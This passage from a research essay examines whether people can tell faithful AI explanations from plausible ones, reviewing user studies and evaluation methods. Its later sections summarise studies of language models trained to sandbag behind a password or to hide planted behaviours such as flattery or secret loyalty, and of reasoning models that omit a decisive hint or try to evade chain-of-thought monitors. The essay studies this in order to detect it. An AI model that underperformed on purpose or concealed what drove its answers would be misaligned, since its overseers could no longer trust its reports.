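Since the predictions never changed, the explanations must have caused most of the difference, although the students had also seen the same rounds before. The task was about as favourable to explanations as one could design, because the rule was short, the students knew it for certain, and two marked squares either matched it or did not. A doctor judging a model rarely has a rule like that. The students also could not check whether the machine had used the marked squares. They compared the explanation with the rule, so they would have reacted the same way to a false explanation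 that marked the same squares.

Teso and Kersting take the drop from 82% to 41% in the last row to mean that the students were sure of their distrust. But a machine that is right for bad reasons should especially be tested on more pictures, to find out how often those reasons lead to wrong answers.

### An audit of wrong predictions

An auditor may want to find individual mistakes rather than a fault in the whole model. Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020), in *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis*, gave 30 people, mostly data science students, the records of 12 patients in hospital with COVID-19. A model had predicted whether each patient would develop acute kidney injury, and it was wrong about six of them. The researchers had selected these mistakes but had not planted a fault in the model.

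For each patient, participants first saw how much each measurement had contributed to the prediction. They then saw a plot of how the prediction would change as the most important measurement varied, and finally two more explanations. After each step they said whether they thought the prediction was right. Their answers were correct 52.2% of the time with one explanation and 65.8% with all four. The share of confident answers ("definitely" yes or no) rose from 23.1% to 35.3%.

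Half of the predictions were wrong, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, and a single explanation was almost useless for this purpose. Part of the later gain came from fewer "I don't know" answers, which counted as incorrect and fell from 12.8% to 5.2%. Among people who gave an opinion, accuracy rose from about 60% to 69%. Participants had also spent longer on each patient by then, and no group spent the same time with only one explanation, so the extra time may explain some of the gain.

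The patients were not typical either. Three experts reviewed 24 cases with all the explanations, and the researchers kept the 12 on which the experts most agreed. This makes the questions fairer, but it leaves out cases where the explanations don't suggest a clear answer. Even in the selected cases, more explanations did not always help. For two of the 12 patients, accuracy fell at one of the steps, and 15 of the 21 people who commented on drawbacks mentioned the mental effort of reading so many plots.

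### Teams that search language models for a planted fault

Researchers have since planted faults in language models, where a fault may be a habit or a hidden aim instead of a reliance on a tag. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set two teams of three or four people against each other. Sandbagging means doing worse on a test than one is able to. The "red" team trained five models, including two sandbaggers, which the "blue" team had to find. The sandbaggers gave poorer answers on some tests unless the question contained a secret password. Like the spurious score, the password provided proof of the fault, because a sandbagger had to score at least ten percentage points higher with it.

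Taylor and colleagues took the idea from an earlier auditing game by Marks and colleagues (2025), but they also let the red team give the harmless models odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to provoke false alarms. The red team succeeded. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying out prompts and measuring internal signs of deception, the blue team had accused all three harmless models and missed one of the two sandbaggers, so it had classified only one of the five models correctly. After another 80 person-hours, in which it could also retrain the models, it classified two correctly. It would have got three right by calling all five harmless.

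The internal measurements pointed to one of the sandbaggers, but they also responded to the harmless models' odd habits, and the team did not know when to trust them. Retraining was the most useful technique. A single example of a correct answer was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance. But retraining sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

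The blue team did not have the training data or know how the red team had trained the models. With the data, it could presumably have looked for questions that contained a password or answers that were wrong on purpose. The game shows how hard the search is without the data, but not how much the data would have helped. It also involved only one blue team and ten models, including five from a simpler practice game, which is too few to show how often such teams fail.

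For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger collection of 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or being secretly loyal to a country, and was also trained not to admit it. An AI agent, rather than a human team, searches for the behaviour. It chats with a model, uses whichever tool the researchers have given it, and makes ten guesses. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which has a second AI system write many text openings for the model to continue.

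The agent did not have the training data here either. With the best tool, it succeeded in over 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less on models that had learned from conversations demonstrating the behaviour. A likely reason is that a model trained on descriptions of its own fault will reproduce parts of them when it has to continue a text, which gives the agent an indirect look at the training data.

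Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. The agent used the tool too little, could not tell the evidence from noise, or did not turn it into the right guess. People had similar problems with pixel maps when the tag was bright in the maps for both faulty and normal models.

These experiments work only if the model actually has the planted fault. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a check of 13 AuditBench models, with an unaltered Qwen3-14B for comparison. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unaltered model did. Only seven of the 13 passed. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that all their main models, built from the larger Llama 3.3, showed the planted behaviour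 more strongly than the original model did, but that is a weaker test. If a model rarely shows its planted fault, an auditor who reports nothing wrong may be right, but the experiment will still count the report as a failure.

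## Experiments with wrong explanations, and what approval can prove

In the experiments with planted faults, researchers changed a model and tested whether its explanations revealed the fault. Other researchers have kept the predictions the same and changed only the explanations, as Kaur and colleagues did when they scrambled the feature names in their survey. If people approve of a wrong explanation about as readily as a right one, their approval is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

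Four such experiments from 2019 to 2023 seem to disagree. In one, absurd explanations made no clear difference. In two others, they lowered people's trust or their estimate of the model's accuracy. In the fourth, people's reactions depended on what they already knew about the subject.

### Guessing ages with useless heatmaps

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked 1,058 online workers to guess people's ages from photographs, a task that people and models both do moderately well. Some participants guessed without help, some saw a model's prediction, and others saw the prediction with a map of the pixels that had supposedly mattered most.

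All the predictions came from one model, but the maps came from three sources. Some were real explanations of that model, and mostly marked the area around the eyes and lines on the face. Others came from a different model, which the researchers had trained on photographs whose background brightness depended on the person's age. These maps often marked the background as well as the face. The rest were random blobs near the edge of the picture, unrelated to any model.

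| What participants saw | Average error of their guesses | Rating of the explanations (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 10.0 years | – |
| Prediction only | 8.4 years | – |
| Prediction and the model's own map | 8.0 years | 5.37 |
| Prediction and the other model's map | 8.5 years | 5.05 |
| Prediction and a random map | 8.7 years | 4.71 |

Seeing the model's predictions made people more accurate, but adding a map of any kind did not significantly improve accuracy further. Chu and colleagues also measured how far each guess was from the model's prediction. They call this trust, though it measures reliance. None of the maps changed this distance significantly. Another group saw a picture of a robot instead of a map and read that the model was a fallible teammate called Pat. Their average error was 8.0 years, the same as with the real maps.

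The experiment does not prove that nonsensical explanations have no effect. The confidence interval for the random maps includes guesses up to 1.48 years further from the prediction, which would be a sizeable loss of reliance. The ratings are also hard to interpret because a single question covered both whether the explanations were easy to understand and whether they seemed reasonable. A participant could have given a high rating to a red blob on a wall just because it was easy to understand.

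The participants' comments suggest why the maps mattered so little. One thought the model had done a poor job of recognising faces, but "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". Anyone looking at a face can tell without a map roughly whether 34 is a sensible guess. Participants also spent only about six seconds on each photograph.

### Meaningless explanations of cats and dogs

In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found a clear effect with only 60 students. Each student watched a system label 40 pictures as cats or dogs. The system was right 95% of the time for half of the students and 70% for the rest. A third of the students saw red boxes around telling features such as ears and snouts, a third saw boxes around background or nondescript patches of fur, and a third saw no boxes. Fourteen people had checked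 the boxes beforehand, and the researchers revised or dropped any boxes that did not clearly look sensible or senseless.

The students then looked at 50 new pictures and said whether the system would get each one right. Those who had seen senseless boxes expected significantly more mistakes than those who had seen sensible boxes or none. The type of explanation accounted for about 28% of the variation in how many mistakes students expected. When the students estimated the system's accuracy directly, the effect was about half as large, and the group shown senseless boxes differed significantly only from the group shown none. Students who had seen sensible boxes did not give higher estimates than those who had seen none.

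The senseless boxes made the students underestimate how often the system had been right, even though they could see this for themselves. It is still reasonable to expect a system that relies on the grass to make more mistakes on new pictures, as the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow shows.

The experiment had no actual classifier. Nourani and colleagues drew the boxes by hand and decided in advance which labels would be wrong. Because there was no model to explain, they varied only how plausible the explanations looked, not whether they were faithful. They point out that a real model might rely on a patch of grass, and a faithful explanation of it would then look as senseless as their implausible boxes.

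### Random words in tweets

*Trust in automated decision making* (Papenmeier, 2019) used real classifiers. Participants played the moderator of a social media channel for teenagers and had to identify offensive tweets with a classifier's help. One classifier was right 97% of the time, another 76%, and a third 3%. Papenmeier trained the third on reversed labels, so that it was nearly always wrong but still had consistent reasons that an explanation could describe.

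The explanations highlighted four words in each tweet, either words that had contributed to the decision or words picked at random. Some participants saw no highlighting. After exclusions, there were 286 participants, with 30 to 38 in each of the nine combinations. The table gives the average trust score for each combination, measured by a questionnaire.

| Classifier's accuracy | No explanation | Faithful words | Random words |
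|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.00 | 2.68 | 2.68 |
| 76% | 2.63 | 2.63 | 2.21 |
| 3% | 2.02 | 1.92 | 1.95 |

Classifier accuracy affected trust the most. Without explanations, trust in the best and worst classifiers differed by almost one point, nearly twice the typical spread among people in the same group. Highlighting random words lowered trust in the middle classifier by 0.42 points, a little less than that spread. For the best classifier, any highlighting lowered trust, and highlighting faithful words did no better than highlighting random ones. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), a paper on the same experiment, concludes that such minimal explanations can harm trust but not improve it.

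Papenmeier suggests that people assume a classifier reasons as they do until they see evidence that it doesn't. If the classifier is almost always right, they have no reason to doubt this until they see a highlighted word they would have ignored, whereas if it is almost always wrong, its mistakes have already shown them that it reasons differently.

The effect of random words may have had little to do with their unfaithfulness to the classifier. When a classifier of offensive language works well, the words that drive its decisions will often be insults, which people would pick too. Random words are therefore implausible to readers as well as unfaithful, and the experiment could not show which property caused the effect.

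The random words weren't entirely wrong, either. Papenmeier cut each tweet down to its highlighted words and reran the classifiers. All three gave the original prediction at least 97% of the time with the faithful words, and 72% to 77% of the time with four random words. The second figure was that high partly because the average tweet had only 14 or 15 words and the random choice often included an important one. A comparison with completely uninformative words might have shown a larger effect.

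Participants' behaviour did not match the trust they reported. They classified tweets twice, so Papenmeier could count how many changed a correct answer to match a mistake by the classifier. For the best classifier, 4 of the 14 people who had the opportunity did this after seeing faithful words, 2 of 17 after random words, and 1 of 23 without explanations. The group without explanations, which reported the most trust, was misled least often. These numbers are too small to rely on, as Papenmeier warns, but they are another reason not to treat a trust questionnaire as a record of behaviour.

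### Doctors, students and a score for faithfulness

Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, separated faithfulness from agreement with expectations by telling participants how faithful each explanation was. They did this with a score:

F = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[g(zᵢ) ≈ f(zᵢ)]

Here the zᵢ are N slightly altered copies of the input, f is the model, and g is the simple formula behind the explanation, as in LIME. F is the share of copies on which f and g give the same or nearly the same output. Participants learned how to read this score and then saw either very high values, such as 0.95, or very low ones, such as 0.05.

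The participants were 22 computer science students and 22 doctors. In the main task, they saw chest X-rays showing either pneumonia or a collapsed lung, each with a highlighted region and a score, and rated whether they would recommend the model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). The highlighted region was either relevant or irrelevant to the diagnosis. In another task, the researchers taught the students, but not the doctors, to tell male from female monarch butterflies, which made the students the experts. The models were imaginary, and participants read that each was 97% accurate.

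| Average rise in recommendation | Doctors, X-rays | Students, X-rays | Taught students, butterflies | Untaught doctors, butterflies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From relevant highlighting, when the score was high | 1.81 | 0.23 | 1.50 | −0.10 |
| From relevant highlighting, when the score was low | 1.11 | 0 | 1.05 | 0.25 |
| From a high score, when the highlighting was relevant | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
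| From a high score, when the highlighting was irrelevant | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

People who knew the subject reacted strongly to the location of the highlighting. The second row is the clearest example, because a score near 0.05 means the explanation hardly matches the model. The location of the highlighting is then almost no evidence about what the model uses, but doctors still rated the model 1.11 points higher when the highlighting was in the right place. One doctor described checking "whether the model looked at the relevant anatomy", which an unfaithful explanation can't show.

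Han and colleagues also conclude that lay people base their trust on faithfulness, but the evidence is thin. Only one of the four lay comparisons, the one on butterflies, was significant. On X-rays with relevant highlighting, a high score had a larger effect on the doctors (0.82) than on the students (0.32). The doctors' result narrowly missed the significance threshold corrected for 36 tests, about 0.0014 (the paper prints 0.0001, apparently by mistake). The doctors may therefore have used the score as well as the anatomy, and the students may have made little use of a score they had just learned about.

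Participants could not judge for themselves whether an explanation was faithful. The experiment tested whether people use that information when someone gives it to them, but most explanation tools don't provide it.

### Why the four experiments differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Chu's participants estimated a person's age from their face, which was itself the best evidence. Nourani's students judged a system as a whole, and Han's participants decided whether to recommend one. Explanations are more relevant to judgements about a system, because it may reach its next answer in the same way.

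Participants also gave the explanations more attention in some experiments than in others. Nourani's students had to rate how well the boxes explained the label, 40 times in a row. Chu's participants were told to consider the map but could type an age without doing so. Some of the nonsense explanations were easier to recognize, too. Nourani and colleagues tested their boxes in advance, and Han and colleagues drew theirs to be obviously wrong, but a random word in a tweet might happen to be an insult and so seem a reasonable explanation.

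The sizes of the effects are less certain than their direction. Nourani's six groups had ten students each, and small experiments that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it. Chu's experiment was much larger, but it did not rule out a moderate drop in reliance.

Despite these differences, none of the experiments shows people recognising an unfaithful explanation by looking at it. People reacted to a bad explanation only when it looked bad or had a low score printed next to it.

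### What a viewer can and cannot see

A person who judges an explanation sees the input, the prediction and the explanation, but not the computation that connects the input to the prediction. If two explanations look the same and only one is true, the person cannot tell which. This is why Jacovi and Goldberg want to exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness. Someone who understood the model well enough to check an explanation directly would not need the explanation.

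Comparing an explanation with the model's predictions helps, but it may not show whether the explanation is true. Suppose every knee X-ray from one hospital has a text tag and a dark border, and X-rays from other hospitals have neither. A model predicts arthritis whenever it finds the tag. According to one explanation, the model relies on the tag; according to another, it relies on the border. Both match every prediction the model has made, but only the first is true. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that when features are correlated, an explanation can match a model perfectly while naming different features from those the model uses. To tell the tag and border explanations apart, someone has to make an X-ray with only the tag or only the border and run the model on it.

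### How much approval is worth

Approval can still be evidence, and its strength depends on how often people approve of unfaithful explanations. Suppose that 100 of 200 explanations are faithful, and that people approve of 80% of the faithful ones and 70% of the unfaithful ones. They then approve of 80 faithful and 70 unfaithful explanations, so the probability that an approved explanation is faithful is 80/150, or 53%, up from 50% before anyone judged it. If people approved of only 20% of the unfaithful ones, the probability would be 80/100, or 80%.

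The general rule is

odds after approval = odds before × (approval rate if faithful / approval rate if unfaithful)

In the first case the ratio is 80/70, or 1.14, and in the second it is 4. A high approval rate by itself is therefore not evidence that the explanations are correct. If a developer reports that 80% of doctors found the explanations convincing, readers can't calculate the ratio unless they also know what percentage would have found wrong explanations convincing. Most of the studies that report approval never showed anyone a wrong explanation.

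Asking more people does not necessarily help. If ten people approved for independent reasons, their ratios of 1.14 would multiply to 3.8, which would raise the probability from 50% to 79%. But ten doctors who look at the same map and know the same anatomy will tend to approve for the same reason. A plausible but false map will probably convince most of them, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond the first doctor's approval.

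The ratio can also fall below 1. If a model relies on a hospital tag, a faithful explanation marks the tag and looks wrong, while an unfaithful one might mark the bone and look right. If people approved of 40% of the faithful explanations of such models and 80% of the unfaithful ones, approval would lower the probability that an explanation is faithful from 50% to 33%. People most need an explanation when a model has a hidden fault, and in those cases their approval may be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful.

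Confidence in an approved explanation also depends on how likely it was to be faithful before anyone approved it. If other tests had shown that 90% of a method's explanations are faithful, and users approve 80% of faithful explanations and 70% of unfaithful ones, approval would raise the probability only from 90% to 91%, so nearly all of the confidence would come from the tests.

### Plausibility matters for use

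One argument for approval ratings is that an explanation nobody accepts is useless, however faithful it is. Nourani's results support this. The students in her study underestimated a system that was right 95% of the time because the boxes looked senseless, and a hospital might abandon a good model for the same reason. Developers therefore need to know whether people can follow an explanation and consider it relevant, and ratings are a reasonable way to find out.

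This justifies collecting the ratings but doesn't make them evidence of faithfulness. Choosing between methods by approval alone is also risky. Suppose one method faithfully shows that a model uses the skin around a lesion, and another unfaithfully highlights the lesion. Dermatologists would probably prefer the second, so a developer who relied on their approval would adopt the method that hides the problem and see the ratings improve.

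Better decisions are stronger evidence than better ratings, but Jacovi and Goldberg note that even better decisions do not establish that explanations are faithful. A program could display a convincing explanation whenever the model was likely to be right and a poor one whenever it was likely to be wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, although none of the explanations described the model. Such a program might be good enough for a bank that only wants its officers to overrule bad predictions, but it would not help an auditor who needs to know whether the model uses postcodes.

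### Whether experts catch nonsense

Experts notice some wrong explanations. The doctors in Han's study rated models much lower when the highlighting was in the wrong part of the chest, while the students, who didn't know the anatomy, hardly reacted. If a software error scrambled a hospital's heatmaps, a radiologist would probably notice within a few cases. Such errors are unrelated to what the radiologist expects to see, so most of them look strange, and the radiologist's approval is some evidence that they are absent.

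Expertise gives much less protection against a wrong explanation that agrees with what the expert believes. The doctors in Han's study favoured relevant highlighting even when a score indicated that they should ignore it. Lakkaraju and Bastani found that misleading explanations can greatly increase the trust that people with legal training place in a model they would otherwise reject.

An expert who objects to an explanation may not know what caused the problem. Kaur's survey participants, for example, blamed the model when its explanations had been scrambled. An objection is a good reason to investigate, but the investigation has to involve the model itself.

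### Predicting the model's output

In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a new input. The advantage is that researchers can score each prediction against the model's actual output. A participant who found an explanation convincing but learned nothing true from it will do badly.

Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, gave such a test to 46 people with experience of machine learning or data science. The model sorted Boston homes into low, medium and high prices from five features, such as the crime rate and the number of rooms. In a trial run, participants had relied on what they already believed about crime rates instead of reading the explanations. The researchers therefore renamed the features F1 to F5, which made it much harder to judge an explanation by its plausibility.

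Participants studied LIME or SHAP explanations of three homes, one in each price class, and then predicted the model's output for two others. The model had misclassified both, so anyone who gave the true price class would be wrong. Of the 92 predictions, 35 were right, 43 were wrong and 14 were "I do not know". The participants then saw explanations of more homes close to the boundary between two classes, including some the model had misclassified, and tried again. This time they got 54 of the 92 right.

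The improvement suggests that examples near a boundary are more informative than typical ones. However, participants answered the same questions about the same two homes both times, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The experiment also had no group that saw the homes and predictions without explanations, so it can't show how much LIME or SHAP contributed.

It does show that people can think they understand the charts when they don't. Earlier in the session, participants had answered questions about two homes, one after the other. The researchers asked 20 of them about the difficulty, and 15 said the first home was harder. One said that by the second home it was clear how to use the charts. None of these 15 had answered the questions about the second home correctly.

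Asking people to predict a model's output can distinguish an informative explanation from one that merely sounds good, but the result depends on which inputs are tested. For the model that relies on a hospital tag, people who believe the explanation about the dark border would predict the output correctly on every ordinary X-ray. They would fail only on X-rays that have the tag or the border but not both. If the test includes no such X-rays, people could score perfectly even though the explanation is false.

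Accurate models cause a similar problem. A person who knows nothing about a model but can do the task will correctly predict a 95% accurate model's output most of the time by giving the right answer. A good test therefore includes cases that the model gets wrong, as Jalali and colleagues' did, and compares people who have explanations with people who don't. It also doesn't show people an explanation of the test case itself, since an explanation that mentions signs of a low price reveals the model's prediction.

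### Tests that need no people

Some tests of faithfulness compare the explanation with the model's actual outputs, without involving people. Two examples are Papenmeier's check, which runs the classifier on only the highlighted words, and erasure. Han's score F could be a third if researchers calculated it instead of making it up.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a different kind of test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with random ones. They started with the layer nearest the output and worked back towards the input, recalculating the map of important pixels after each step. Randomizing all the weights erases everything the network learned, so if the map still looks the same as before, it cannot have been describing what the network learned.

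Simple gradient maps changed a lot under this test, but maps from guided backpropagation, which later did so badly in the tests with hospital tags, hardly changed. They trace the outlines of objects much like an edge detector, which uses no trained model. A sharp outline of a bird looks like a good explanation of the prediction "bird", so people would probably have approved of it both before and after the network lost what it had learned.

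In a companion test, the researchers trained a second network on pictures with randomly shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. A faithful method should produce different maps for the two networks, because they have learned different things.

For the bank's loan model, a developer could replace the weights with random values and explain the nurse's refusal again. If the attribution still gave about 35 points to postcode, the score would reflect the nurse's record or the attribution method, since random weights contain nothing learned about postcodes.

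Failing the randomisation test is strong evidence against a method, but passing it proves little. Chu's random blobs would pass if the program drew new ones each time, because they would change whenever the weights did. A method that gave every score the wrong sign would also pass. Randomisation can rule out explanations that ignore the model, while erasure and the planted faults of the previous experiments test whether an explanation identifies the right feature.

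Erasing part of an image may change the prediction merely because the edited image is strange. An X-ray with a grey rectangle over the knee is unlike anything in the model's training data. Tests that involve no people therefore need several versions too. For instance, a researcher could cover the region with grey, then with blurred pixels, then with part of another X-ray, and check whether the result stays the same.

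### Explanations that language models write

Language models can write explanations in ordinary prose, which makes it harder to tell plausible explanations from faithful ones. Unlike a heatmap on the wrong part of a picture, an unfaithful explanation in fluent prose rarely looks wrong, as the favourable ratings of MetaExplainer's poorly supported answers suggest.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues applied output prediction to such texts in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The researchers asked the model the follow-up question and checked whether its answer matched the expectation. Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often led to wrong expectations. The explanations that people found more plausible did not predict the model's answers any better, so the ratio in the calculation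 above was close to 1.

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, this reasoning could influence the answer, but it may still leave out what decided it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favours a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

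A reader could not have detected the omission from the text. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so it may have seemed more thorough. The researchers knew about the omission because they had run the same question without the hint. Both models date from early 2025, and the percentages may differ for current ones, but this comparison is necessary for any model.

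Emmons, Jenner and colleagues reported a more hopeful result in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They distinguish reasoning that a model needs to reach its answer from reasoning it could do without. A model can take a hint without writing anything down, but on a hard enough problem it has to work through intermediate steps in the text. When the researchers made tasks hard enough to require this, the models struggled to hide what they were doing unless they had considerable help. Written reasoning may therefore be more informative on difficult tasks than on easy ones.

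Even if the text contains the steps that mattered, readers may not recognise them. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg tested this in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025). They asked people which earlier step in a reasoning text had influenced a later one, and used experiments on the model to determine the correct answers. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions where most participants agreed, the majority answer was right only 42% of the time.

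The participants read the texts as they would read a person's argument, in which the conclusion follows from the sentences that support it. The texts were not necessarily false, but the model's later steps often depended on something else. The result also suggests that agreement among readers adds limited evidence, because people who read in the same way can make the same mistake.
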